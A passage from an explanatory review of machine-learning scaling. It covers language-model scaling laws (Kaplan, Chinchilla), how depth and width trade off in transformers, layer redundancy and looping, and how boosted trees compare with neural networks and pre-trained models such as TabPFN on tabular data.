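Existing curves may not be precise enough to test this. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues fitted a power law with a floor to the results of a vision transformer trained on up to 500 million images, and exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted almost equally well. The best fit, 0.24, would mean that halving the removable error takes 18 times as much data. When they continued training to between one and two billion images, the exponent that had best predicted the new results was 0.40, which would mean about 6 times as much.

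## Language models: how data, size and depth trade off

Hestness and colleagues trained their word models on at most about 400 million words. Five years later, developers were training language models on more than a trillion words and word pieces, and had formulas for how large a model should be for a given amount of text. Those formulas measure size only by the total number of parameters, regardless of the number of layers. Newer studies add a separate term for depth, and the leading explanation for it is that most layers do similar work.

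### Tables of counts against neural networks

Before neural networks became standard, a language model was usually a table of counts. A 5-gram model counts every sequence of up to five words in its training text. To estimate the chance that "mat" follows "cat sat on the", it divides the count of "cat sat on the mat" by the count of "cat sat on the". It also mixes in estimates from shorter sequences, such as "on the mat", in case the longer one is rare or missing.

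The table grows with the text, as Winnow's list of features did. But each entry is separate, so counts of what follows "the cat sat" don't improve the estimate of what follows "a kitten slept". A neural language model first turns each word into a list of numbers, which training adjusts. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar lists, so what the network learns about "cat" partly applies to "kitten". Zhu and colleagues' part models benefited similarly from using one eye template for every face.

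Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, published about 0.8 billion words of text for comparing the two approaches. They scored models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy. A model with a perplexity of 68 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among 68 equally likely words. Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, later trained LSTMs, the recurrent networks that Hestness and colleagues used, on the same text.

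| Model | Parameters | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5-gram table, 15 million sequences | 0.03 billion | 243.2 |
| 5-gram table, 1.1 billion sequences | 1.76 billion | 67.6 |
| LSTM with 512 units | 0.82 billion | 54.1 |
| LSTM with 2,048 units | 0.83 billion | 43.7 |
| Two-layer LSTM with 8,192 units per layer | 1.04 billion | 30.0 |

The best network had about 40 per cent fewer parameters than the full table and less than half its perplexity. It did better on words of every frequency, especially on rare ones. The full table has more entries than the text has words. Keeping only 15 million of them more than tripled the perplexity, which supports Halevy and colleagues' advice to keep rare events.

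The two small LSTMs show again that parameter count is a poor guide to capacity. Nearly all their parameters are in the vectors for the 793,471 words in the vocabulary, so quadrupling the recurrent units barely changed the total, but it lowered the perplexity by ten points.

The networks' advantage seems to come mostly from long contexts. *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (2017) reports results for LSTMs limited to a few preceding words. With four words, as in the 5-gram table, the LSTM had a perplexity of 70, no better than the table's. With eight words its perplexity fell to 54, and with twelve to 49. Count tables gain far less from longer contexts. In *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (2014), going from four preceding words to seven lowered a table's perplexity only from 67.6 to 62.9. Most long sequences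 in a new text don't occur in the training text, so a table has no entry for them, while a network can still use their resemblance to sequences that do.

All these models were trained on the same amount of text, so the comparison does not show which model's learning curve is steeper. The networks also needed far more computation. The full table took three hours on 100 processors, and the best LSTM took three weeks on 32 graphics processors.

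### The scaling laws of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss of transformers depends on size and data. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and trained on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. A token is a word or a piece of one, and 16 billion words made about 23 billion tokens. The loss, which is the cross-entropy per token, followed two power laws:

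loss ∝ (parameters)^(−0.076) when there is plenty of text

loss ∝ (tokens)^(−0.095) when the model is large enough

Increasing the parameters tenfold lowered the loss by 16 per cent, and increasing the text tenfold lowered it by 20 per cent. To measure the effect of text, Kaplan and colleagues trained the same 36-layer model on larger and larger parts of the dataset, and its loss showed no sign of levelling off. They also trained LSTMs, which matched transformers of the same size on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones.

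A developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about

C = 6 × N × D

arithmetic operations. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and training needs about four more to work out how to change the weights. From their measurements, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the budget should make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text.

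Developers mostly enlarged their models without adding training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but each was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

### The correction of 2022

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found that existing large language models were much too large for their computing budgets. They trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one of their three methods, they fixed the computing budget and trained models of many sizes, each on as much text as the budget allowed. The smallest models lacked capacity and the largest were trained on too little text, so the loss was lowest at a size in between. They repeated this for nine budgets to see how the best size grew with the budget. All three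 methods gave nearly the same result, that parameters and tokens should grow at about equal rates.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets the size of training steps and usually starts high and ends low. Kaplan and colleagues used the same fixed-length schedule for all their models. The loss partway through such a schedule is higher than it would be in a run planned to end at that point, and this distorted their estimate of how much additional text helps. Most of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained were also smaller, many with fewer than 100 million parameters.

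Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one formula:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The second term comes from what a model with N parameters cannot represent, and the third from training on limited text for a limited number of steps. A model of fixed size therefore levels off at E + A/N^α, which is the floor F_T in Novikov's decomposition.

The exponents are about 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for tokens, several times larger than in Kaplan and colleagues' laws. At least part of the difference arises because the earlier laws lack the floor E. With an exponent of 0.28, halving the part of the loss that comes from limited text takes about 12 times as many tokens. With the earlier token exponent of 0.095 and no floor, halving the whole loss would take about 1,500 times as many.

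If the budget C fixes N × D, the loss in the formula is lowest when N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). When α and β are equal, N and D both grow as the square root of the budget, which is the equal-growth rule. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted exponents give a power of 0.46 for N, close to the 0.5 of equal growth.

To test the rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same computation as Gopher.

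| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Layers | 80 | 80 |
| Width | 16,384 | 8,192 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| A set of 62 varied tasks (BIG-bench) | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Chinchilla outscored Gopher in 51 of the 57 exam subjects. The comparison was imperfect, because Chinchilla also used a slightly different optimisation method and mix of text, and there were only two runs at this scale. But such a large improvement from a model a quarter the size is strong evidence that Gopher was trained on too little text. Both models have 80 layers, so depth does not explain the difference.

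### One budget worked through

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual short form of the rule, about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N into the formula for computation gives C = 120N², so N = √(C/120).

With 10^25 training operations, the best model has about 289 billion parameters and trains on about 5.8 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues project very similar figures for a 280-billion-parameter model, at 9.9 × 10^24 operations and 5.9 trillion tokens. With four times as many operations, the best model has twice as many parameters and trains on twice as many tokens.

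This budget is about 17 times Gopher's, so scaling Gopher up by the 2020 rule would instead give about 2.2 trillion parameters and only 650 billion tokens.

### Dividing the parameters between layers and width

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention collects information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part then processes each token separately. If the width is w, the usual design has 4w² weights in the attention part and 8w² in the feed-forward part. With L layers, the total is

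N ≈ 12 × L × w²

For Chinchilla this gives 64 billion parameters, a little below the full count because it leaves out the vocabulary parameters. At a fixed parameter count, quadrupling the number of layers halves the width, so the developer with 289 billion parameters could build 80 layers about 17,300 units wide or 320 layers about 8,700 units wide.

Both models would need about the same number of operations, but the deeper one would need about twice as much memory for intermediate results during training. Hoffmann and colleagues made their models somewhat shallower than earlier work recommended because shallower models ran faster on their hardware.

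Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's shape hardly affected its loss. A model with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600. Only models with fewer than two layers or extreme shapes departed from the common trend. But by their own scaling exponent, lowering the loss by 3 per cent takes about one and a half times as many parameters, so a difference of that size can still matter.

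Later comparisons at equal size disagree about which shape is better:

- *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two models with 1.01 billion parameters each. The one with 36 layers was consistently better than the wider one with 9.
- *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares models with 3 billion parameters. A shallow, wide model had a lower training loss than one with 512 layers. Their average scores on later tests were close, but the deep one did better on harder benchmarks such as school mathematics problems.
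- Fahim and Karim, who found that a 64-layer model did worse than a 32-layer one, put the gap at 0.12 nats, the unit of cross-entropy. That means the 64-layer model gave the correct token about 11 per cent less probability on average. It had 7 per cent fewer parameters, which is too small a difference to explain the gap.

Difficulty training deep networks may explain part of the disagreement. In the 3-billion-parameter comparison, changing how the 512-layer network rescales its signals raised its average score from 52.3 to 55.5, compared with 52.2 for the wide model. Residual connections, introduced by He and colleagues, had a similar effect on image networks.

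The studies also disagree about how a model's shape should change as computation increases. Fahim and Karim's fit to 30 models implies that with ten times the computation, width should grow by a factor of 2.2 and depth by a factor of only 1.3. *Getting ViT in Shape* found that in vision transformers, depth should grow faster than width.

### A separate term for depth

In the 2022 formula, a parameter has the same effect whether it adds width or depth. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* replaces the single term for parameters with one for width and one for depth, as in Liu and Gore's formula, but fits the exponents to data. It uses 203 of Hoffmann and colleagues' published runs, leaving out the 40 with the highest losses. The best fit has exponents of 0.98 for width, 1.2 for depth and 0.30 for tokens, and is off by 0.4 per cent on average. (The depth exponent of 1.01 mentioned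 earlier is an average over 200 resamplings of the same data.) Fits to four fifths of the runs predicted the remaining fifth about as accurately.

If the exponents for width and depth are both 1, the best width and depth for a given number of parameters grow in proportion to each other. Doubling both multiplies the parameters by eight and halves the width and depth terms of the loss, so the loss due to limited size is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of parameters. This exponent of 1/3 agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.34. Liu and Gore found that the losses of Farseer, a separately trained family of models, fit the same pattern.

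The split between width and depth is less certain than the fit suggests, because Hoffmann and colleagues' larger models were both wider and deeper, with the number of layers growing roughly as width^0.67. Along that trend, a term that falls as depth^1.2 also falls as width^0.8, which is hard to tell apart from the width term. The direct fit gives the depth exponent an uncertainty of 0.3. The form of the equation comes from earlier findings and partial theories, not a full derivation. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) notes that existing theory could not separate the benefits of width and depth from the benefit of having more parameters.

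Three mechanisms could explain why error would fall in inverse proportion to depth. Layers might build on each other, as in the random hierarchy model, with later layers handling more abstract structure. They might instead take small steps along a smooth path towards the answer. Or they might all make roughly the same correction, each with its own error, so that the errors partly cancel.

The study looked for signs of each in Pythia, a family of open language models, by measuring how far each layer turned the list of numbers that represents a token. In a 24-layer model, the first and last layers turned it by nearly a right angle, and the layers between them turned it by small, similar amounts. For 99.6 per cent of tokens, the turning was spread evenly over the middle layers. In deeper models each middle layer turned the list less, roughly in inverse proportion to depth, and neighbouring layers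 changed it in nearly unrelated directions. This pattern does not look like a hierarchy or a smooth path.

Errors that partly cancel would give the right exponent, 1. The average of L independent errors has a typical size proportional to 1/√L, and near its minimum the loss rises with the square of the error, so the excess loss falls as 1/L. In small artificial networks, the exponent rose towards 3 with enough training when the networks learned a smooth path, but stayed near 1 when they learned a series of unrelated steps.

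This leaves room for some kinds of composition. When a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown", an early group of layers seems to retrieve facts about the Space Needle, and a later group picks out "Seattle". Layers may average within groups that have different functions.

### Why layers might repeat each other's work

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, suggest that loss falls in inverse proportion to depth because of the way attention selects tokens. They trained small transformers to find the two stored examples most similar to a new one and average their labels. Ordinary attention uses a softmax, which lets a layer concentrate on a few tokens. With the softmax, the loss followed this pattern whatever the statistics of the inputs, but without it the loss levelled off after one or two layers.

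They split the loss of a model with L layers into two parts. Each layer makes its own prediction and the model averages them. If A is the average squared error of one layer and C is the average product of the errors of two different layers, then

loss = C + (A − C)/L

C measures the error that the layers share. If A is 1 and C is 0.2, the loss is 1 with one layer, 0.4 with four and 0.25 with 16, and adding more layers never brings it below 0.2. Extra depth in such a model removes only the errors that its layers don't share.

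The main model's design almost guarantees inverse-depth scaling, because every layer works from the same unchanged examples and so cannot build on what earlier layers did to them. Peng and colleagues also saw signs of it in versions closer to standard transformers.

### Do models use their later layers?

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted layers from trained language models. They removed a block of layers whose output was similar to its input, connected the layers on either side, and trained the model briefly to repair the damage. Llama-2-70B, which has 80 layers, lost little accuracy on exam questions until about half its layers were gone, when its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. The threshold was around 35 per cent for Mistral 7B and 20 per cent for the Qwen models.

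Loss on ordinary text rose steadily with each layer removed, and scores on school mathematics problems fell after any removal. So the deeper layers do contribute, though not much to answering questions that test stored knowledge.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B changed the running total much less than those in the first half. Skipping a second-half layer at earlier tokens had little effect on the model's predictions for later tokens. These layers still mattered for predicting the next token, whose probabilities they seemed to refine.

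If the model solved problems in stages, it should use more layers for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this in mathematics problems of increasing difficulty or in questions that require combining several facts. When they fitted linear maps between the layers of a small Qwen model and those of a larger, deeper one, each layer of the deep model matched best with the layer at the same relative position in the small one, as though the deep model had spread the same computation over more layers.

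Their samples were small, often 10 or 20 examples, but *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports the same under-use of depth in Qwen-2.5 models across sizes, training methods and tasks. However, *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) finds that GPT-2 and Pythia models used more layers on harder examples after they were retrained on a relational reasoning task without trying to preserve their general language ability. So the architecture allows models to use more layers on harder examples, even if ordinary training rarely produces this behavior.

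Part of the explanation is that each transformer layer adds its output to a running total, as residual connections do in image networks. If every layer added a vector of the same length in an unrelated direction, the total after 80 layers would be about nine times as long as one contribution, so a late layer could turn it only slightly. Training can enlarge the later contributions, but the usual penalty on large weights discourages this. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compares models with a neutral baseline and likewise attributes the redundancy to the design, not to faulty training. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) cautions that a layer that contributes less may still compute something useful.

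Judging layers by removing them is also risky. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, tried every combination of groups of layers, about 53,000 shortened models. Removing layers from separate places worked best when nothing replaced them, but removing one continuous block worked best when a simple linear map took their place. The map could do much of what neighbouring layers did together. These experiments show that a trained model can work without some of its layers, but not that a shallower model trained from scratch would have done as well.

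### Using the same layers again

A looped transformer passes its signal through the same block of layers several times, so unlike an ordinary model, it can be made deeper without adding parameters. For example, a model with two layers at the start, five in the middle that run four times, and two at the end applies 24 layers but stores the weights of only nine.

Looping, or applying the same layers repeatedly, saves parameters but not computation. Kaplan and colleagues found that transformers with reused layers did slightly better than ordinary ones with the same number of parameters, but needed more operations per parameter. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compares models that apply the same number of layers but store different numbers of them, and gives a formula for the loss with separate terms for reused and single-use parameters. *Parcae* (2026) also finds predictable scaling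 laws for looped models, though so far only for small ones, and notes that models trained with more loops need more passes when in use to reach the same quality. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) extends the approach to models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, and describes earlier results in which looping helped most on reasoning tasks.

In a looped model, the effects of repeated passes partly overlap. *Accordion* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers removed the repeats of three neighbouring layers. Removing each layer's repeats separately raised the loss by amounts that summed to 24.65 thousandths of a nat, but removing all three layers' repeats together raised it by only 8.07 thousandths. For layers spaced apart, the separate increases added up almost exactly to the increase from removing the repeats together. Su and colleagues found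 a similar overlap among neighbouring layers in ordinary models.

Csordás and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with a looped one, each with 244 million parameters, on artificial mathematics problems. The looped model used more of its depth. Both models were tested on multiplications and divisions longer than those in training. When trained to predict the questions as well as the answers, the looped model scored 36 per cent and the ordinary model 41 per cent. When trained to predict only the answers, the looped model scored 63 per cent and the ordinary model 48 per cent. Both the design and the training task therefore affect how well a model uses its layers.

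### Depth as a source of capacity

Deep networks are usually said to keep improving because one can always add layers. For language models, there is good evidence for part of this explanation. A model of fixed size levels off as data grows, and a larger one levels off at a lower loss. Adding layers is one way to make a model larger, and the separate depth term suggests that it reduces that loss even when the width stays the same.

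The evidence that depth plays a special role is much weaker. In the formula with separate terms, extra layers do not make the learning curve steeper, and Chinchilla beat Gopher without extra layers. In theory, a deep network can represent far more complicated rules than a shallow one of the same size, but measurements of Llama, Qwen and Pythia suggest that ordinary language models leave much of that ability unused.

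Mathematics and reasoning are the most likely exceptions. The 512-layer model did better on them than the wide one, and removing layers hurt performance on them first. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 open models and found that deeper ones generally scored higher on benchmarks, even after controlling for other measures of size. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that they did not find models solving problems in stages. Later layers may help by making each calculation more accurate, and small errors may affect answers to mathematics problems more than answers to other questions.

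### What more pre-training still buys

Pre-training on more text keeps lowering the loss, but slowly. Liu and Gore calculate that when model size and training text grow in the best proportion, the removable loss falls inversely with the one-sixth power of the computation. Halving it takes 64 times the computation, with eight times the parameters and eight times the text, assuming that much text exists. By the same law, a better method that removes a fifth of the removable loss helps as much as using nearly four times the computation.

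Such improvements can come from ordinary choices. *Index SLM Technical Report* describes a lasting advantage in a 1-billion-parameter model from raising the maximum learning rate from 0.0002 to 0.0005. Chinchilla's gain over Gopher also came from an ordinary choice, a better split of the same training compute between model size and data.

Developers now often ignore the 20-token rule on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that the rule minimises the loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. That 1-billion-parameter model was trained on a trillion tokens, or 1,000 per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies that most of its remaining removable loss comes from its limited size, so its training went far into the flat part of its learning curve. Training a small model for this long makes sense if it will answer millions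 of questions, because small models are cheaper to run.

Reinforcement learning improves models in ways that these curves do not measure. After pre-training, developers train models on problems whose answers can be checked and reward correct solutions, and the models learn to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. The 2020 and 2022 scaling laws do not cover this stage because they describe the loss on ordinary text. A model can become much better at mathematics while its pre-training loss stays the same.

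Writing out reasoning also adds depth. Each token passes through all the layers, and the next token can build on it, so a computation in an 80-layer model that writes 100 tokens can run through up to 8,000 layers in sequence. The Qwen models with under-used layers included versions trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Training models to reason may therefore help more through the extra steps they write down than through fuller use of their existing layers.

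## Tables of numbers and categories: where tree methods hold out

Banks, hospitals and shops keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each customer or patient and a column for each fact about them, such as age or postcode. Boosted decision trees beat networks on most tables for years, and on tables with millions of rows the best networks now lead them only narrowly. Ng's chart would suggest a larger gap, with large networks pulling away from classical learners as the data grow, as they do on photographs and text.

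### How boosted trees grow

*OmniTabBench* (2026) traces boosted trees to a 2001 paper by Jerome Friedman. The method builds a model one small tree at a time, and each new tree predicts the errors left by the earlier ones.

| Flat | Over 60 m² | Garden | Price | Starting prediction | After one tree | After two trees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | No | No | 100 | 180 | 145 | 131 |
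| B | No | No | 120 | 180 | 145 | 131 |
| C | Yes | No | 200 | 180 | 215 | 201 |
| D | Yes | Yes | 300 | 180 | 215 | 258 |

The starting prediction is the average price, 180, which is too high by 80 and 60 for the small flats and too low by 20 and 120 for the large ones. The first tree splits the flats by size. The average correction is −70 for the small ones and +70 for the large ones, and the model adds half of that to its predictions. The second tree does the same with the errors that are left, this time splitting by garden. The average error falls from 70 to 42.5 and then to 21. (Real models usually add much less than half of each correction, so they need hundreds or thousands of trees.)

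To price a new flat, the model sends it down every tree and adds up the corrections it finds at the ends, called leaves. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, the most widely used programs for this, also handle categories and missing values.

The size of a boosted tree model is not fixed in advance. The builder usually holds back some rows and stops adding trees when the error on those rows stops falling. With few rows this happens early, because later trees fit accidents of the sample. More rows average out those accidents, so more trees are useful, and each tree can have more levels before its leaves run short of examples. In *TabPack*, Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and colleagues (2026) let XGBoost build up to 4,000 trees with as many as 14 levels each, and stopped it after 200 trees without improvement. That allows about 65 million leaves, nearly five times the number of rows in their largest table.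 A boosted model of this kind is a growing-capacity learner, like Banko and Brill's Winnow, so there is no reason to expect it to plateau early.

A boosted model with fixed settings behaves differently. In *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, Ding (2026) had 127 graduate students run the same instructions on 18 tables with between 303 and 53,940 rows, and fitted a power law with a floor to each learning curve. Boosted trees had a median exponent of 0.48, so ten times as many rows cut the error above the floor to about a third. The median floor, the error the fitted curve approaches as rows are added, was 0.21. For the classification tables, the error is 1 minus the AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

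Ding concludes that on tables the floor limits performance more than the exponent does. But the students kept the same settings at every data size. If these were the software's defaults, 100 trees with at most eight leaves each, the model could store only 800 corrections however many rows it was trained on. The floor therefore includes both irreducible error and error from limited capacity, which the builder could have removed. Ding also notes that the exponents are larger than those of language models, but the language-model exponents were fitted without a floor, which makes a curve look shallower.

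### Why networks fell behind

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared three tree methods with four neural networks on 45 tables, using at most 10,000 training rows from each. They tried about 400 combinations of settings for each method on each table, and the tree methods were ahead after any number of trials. Most of the gap remained on tables that contained only numbers, so categories such as postcodes, a popular explanation for the networks' difficulties, don't account for most of it.

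To find out why, they altered the tables and watched how the gap changed.

The researchers first smoothed the training labels by replacing each one with a weighted average of the labels of similar rows. Slight smoothing clearly lowered the accuracy of the trees but hardly affected the networks. So the trees had learned abrupt changes in the labels between similar rows that the networks had missed. On a table about electricity prices, for example, a random forest (an average of many separately grown trees) learned a jagged pattern in the date column. It reached 85 per cent accuracy using two columns, while a plain network reached 80.

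Useless columns were another cause of the gap between trees and plain networks. Removing the least informative half of the columns in these tables made little difference to boosted trees. Removing such columns narrowed the gap, and adding columns of random numbers widened it.

In the most telling test, networks beat trees after the columns were randomly mixed together. For example, replacing age and income with 0.8 × age + 0.6 × income and 0.8 × income − 0.6 × age loses no information, because the mixing can be reversed. But a tree splits on one column at a time. A rule such as "age over 40", which took one split before, now has a diagonal boundary across the two new columns, and the tree has to approximate it with a staircase of splits. A plain network already takes weighted sums of all the columns, so the mixing changes nothing for it.

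The plain network's insensitivity to mixing columns is therefore a weakness on ordinary tables. It starts with no bias toward the original columns and has to learn from the rows which ones to ignore. Ng proved in 2004 that any learner insensitive to such mixing needs, in the worst case, a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns. Trees favor single columns, an inductive bias that suits tables.

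Much of the networks' later progress came from giving them a similar bias. Gorishniy and colleagues turn each number x into a short list that contains x and several waves, cos(wx + b), before the network mixes the columns. The network learns each w and b during training. These lists let the network respond sharply to a change in one column. On a table of Californian house prices with 13,209 training rows, they report a typical error of 0.482 for a plain network, 0.438 for the same kind of network with the lists, and 0.433 for XGBoost. The lists closed about 90 per cent of the gap to XGBoost.

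### What happens as tables grow

Studies seem to disagree about whether larger tables favor networks or trees. When Grinsztajn and colleagues increased the training set from 10,000 to 50,000 rows, on the tables that had enough, the networks came closer to the trees in most cases. McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?*, found that trees did relatively better on larger tables. They compared 19 methods on 176 tables with between 32 and about a million rows, and XGBoost was the best on the seven largest.

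The two studies measured different things, though. Grinsztajn and colleagues took the same table at two sizes, as a learning curve requires, whereas McElfresh and colleagues compared different tables. A large table may also be more irregular than a small one, with a few extreme values or very lopsided distributions in some columns, and McElfresh and colleagues found that trees did better on irregular tables too. They also limited each training run to two hours, which may have held back the slower networks on the largest tables.

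Their other results are a reason not to read much into small differences between methods. CatBoost had the best average rank on the 98 tables that nearly all the methods could handle, but that was only 5.5 out of 19. Almost every method came first on one table and last on another. On about a third of the tables, adjusting CatBoost's settings a little helped more than choosing between trees and networks.

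Gorishniy and colleagues provide the best test with millions of rows. Their TabPack trains 64 small networks at once, with different settings, and averages the predictions of up to 32 of them. They tried it on five industrial datasets where the test rows come later in time than the training rows. In four of the datasets, the task is to predict a number, and the table below gives the typical error.

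| Task | Training rows | XGBoost | One network | TabPack | TabPack's gain over XGBoost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Route planning | 6.4 million | 0.1602 | 0.1586 | 0.1572 | 1.9% |
| Cooking times | 9.1 million | 0.4782 | 0.4780 | 0.4758 | 0.5% |
| Delivery times | 11.2 million | 0.5413 | 0.5422 | 0.5404 | 0.2% |
| Weather | 13.6 million | 1.4158 | 1.4567 | 1.3899 | 1.8% |

On the fifth, which is about loan defaults, XGBoost beat TabPack, and another ensemble of networks narrowly beat both.

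The networks win at this scale, as expected from the chart, but only slightly, and more reliably when many are combined. The single network beat XGBoost on only two of the five tables, by 1 per cent on route planning and hardly at all on cooking times, and it was clearly worse on the largest table. XGBoost may have been at a disadvantage, because Gorishniy and colleagues reused settings they had chosen on much smaller samples of the same tables. *TabLoRA* (2026), which compares methods on 16 large tables, also reports poor results for a plain network and concludes that scaling one up is not enough.

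These rankings compare the methods at only one size per table, so they don't show which learning curve is steeper. They do rule out the idea that boosted trees had levelled off while networks pulled far ahead. If the trees had stopped improving at a few hundred thousand rows, a learner that was still improving should have had a bigger lead by 13 million.

### Training on artificial tables

The largest recent change has come from pre-trained networks, which do most of their learning before they receive the user's table. The best known is TabPFN, developed by the company Prior Labs.

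Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes how the newest major version of TabPFN was trained. A program chooses a number of rows and columns and draws a random diagram of causes and effects. It feeds random numbers in at the starting points and passes them along the arrows through randomly chosen formulas. Some of the resulting quantities become the columns of a table, and one becomes the answer to predict. A transformer receives the whole table with some answers hidden, and training adjusts its weights to predict them. The process repeats with a new table generated from different causes and formulas.

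By the end the transformer has learned a general procedure for getting from labelled rows to predictions. The user supplies a real table and the new rows together, as a single input, and the weights stay as they are. When TabPFN-3 has to choose between classes, its last step gives every labelled row a weight for its similarity to the new row, and averages the labels:

p = α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ

If a table holds three customers with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the first cancelled a subscription, the model predicts a 60 per cent chance that the new customer will cancel. This is close to a kernel method, except that TabPFN-3 learned its similarity measure from artificial tables and adapts it to the other rows in the input.

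Pre-training takes an enormous amount of data. The first TabPFN trained on millions of artificial tables, and a rival called TabFM on hundreds of millions, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). TabPFN-3 trained on more than 8 trillion tokens, nearly six times as many as Chinchilla, although a table token and a text token are hardly the same unit. The program that generates the tables also produces the correct answers, so nobody has to label the data.

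Because TabPFN is pre-trained, its user needs far fewer rows. McElfresh and colleagues gave the first TabPFN a random sample of at most 3,000 rows from each table, while the other methods could use everything. Its average rank was 5.9, slightly behind CatBoost's 5.5. On the 57 tables with no more than 1,250 rows, it had the best average rank of any method. Pre-training on photographs likewise reduces the data needed for the task at hand, because the network has already learned from a much larger collection.

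The artificial tables also determine what the model is good at. TabPFN-2.5 had trouble with columns whose effect rises and falls rapidly, so Prior Labs added more such patterns to the generator. A learner trained from scratch would instead have needed more rows of the user's own data.

Attention also limits how many rows tabular foundation models can handle, because it compares each row with every other. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the computation therefore grows with the square of the number of rows, as in kernel regression. The first TabPFN handled about 1,000 rows. TabPFN-3 compresses each row into a single list of numbers before comparing rows, and Prior Labs supports it for up to a million rows if the table has at most 200 columns.

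### The ranking in late 2026

Researchers now maintain leaderboards for tables and add new methods as they appear. *TabArena* (2025) started one with 16 models and 51 tables, chosen from 1,053 candidates. It found that the best networks trained from scratch did about as well as boosted trees or better. Pre-trained models have since taken the top places. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3 won more than 80 per cent of its comparisons with each of the three main tree programs, even when several versions of each tree program were tuned and combined.

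TabArena's tables have at most 100,000 rows. *Beyond IID* (2026) presents a wider test, BeyondArena, with 142 tables of up to a million rows. Pre-trained models clearly won on half of them and matched the best other methods on another fifth. They lost on the 22 tables with more than 100,000 rows, and on tables where the test rows come from groups absent from the training rows, such as a new hospital. Their apparent weakness on tables with many columns and on predictions about the future largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for the number of rows.

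In Prior Labs' own tests on 13 tables with 100,000 to a million rows, TabPFN-3 beat boosted trees that had eight hours of tuning, whereas *Beyond IID* puts it far behind at these sizes. Several *Beyond IID* authors work for Prior Labs, so bias against the company's model is an unlikely explanation. The choice of tables probably matters more, because Prior Labs tested only tables with up to 200 columns. On the loan-default table that Gorishniy and colleagues used, which has 1.1 million rows and 696 columns, TabPFN-3 had an AUROC of 0.849 against XGBoost's 0.873. It ran out of memory on their other four tables.

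| Training rows | Usually ahead | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 100,000 | Pre-trained table models | 120 tables in *Beyond IID* |
| 100,000 to 1 million | Tuned boosted trees and networks trained from scratch | 22 tables in *Beyond IID* |
| More than 1 million | Ensembles of small networks, with XGBoost close behind | Five tables in *TabPack* |

More recent results are consistent with the top row of this table. *Tabular Models Benchmark* (Kalelioğlu, October 2026) compared 13 models on 19 datasets of up to 48,800 rows. LimiX-2, Kumo-Tabular and TabPFN-3.5 ranked highest, and XGBoost ranked last. But XGBoost ranked below even logistic regression, which is so unlike other results that the lower half of the ranking deserves little trust.

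This order is almost the reverse of the one in Ng's chart. The big transformers do best when the user has little data, because they have already been trained on other data. Smaller models trained from scratch overtake them when the user's table is large enough.

### What depth adds on a table

The networks in these comparisons are mostly shallow. Those in TabPack have one to three layers, even on 13.6 million rows. Grinsztajn and colleagues found that deeper trees tended to be more accurate, while deeper networks tended to be slightly less accurate, both for plain networks of one to eight layers and for residual networks of up to 16.

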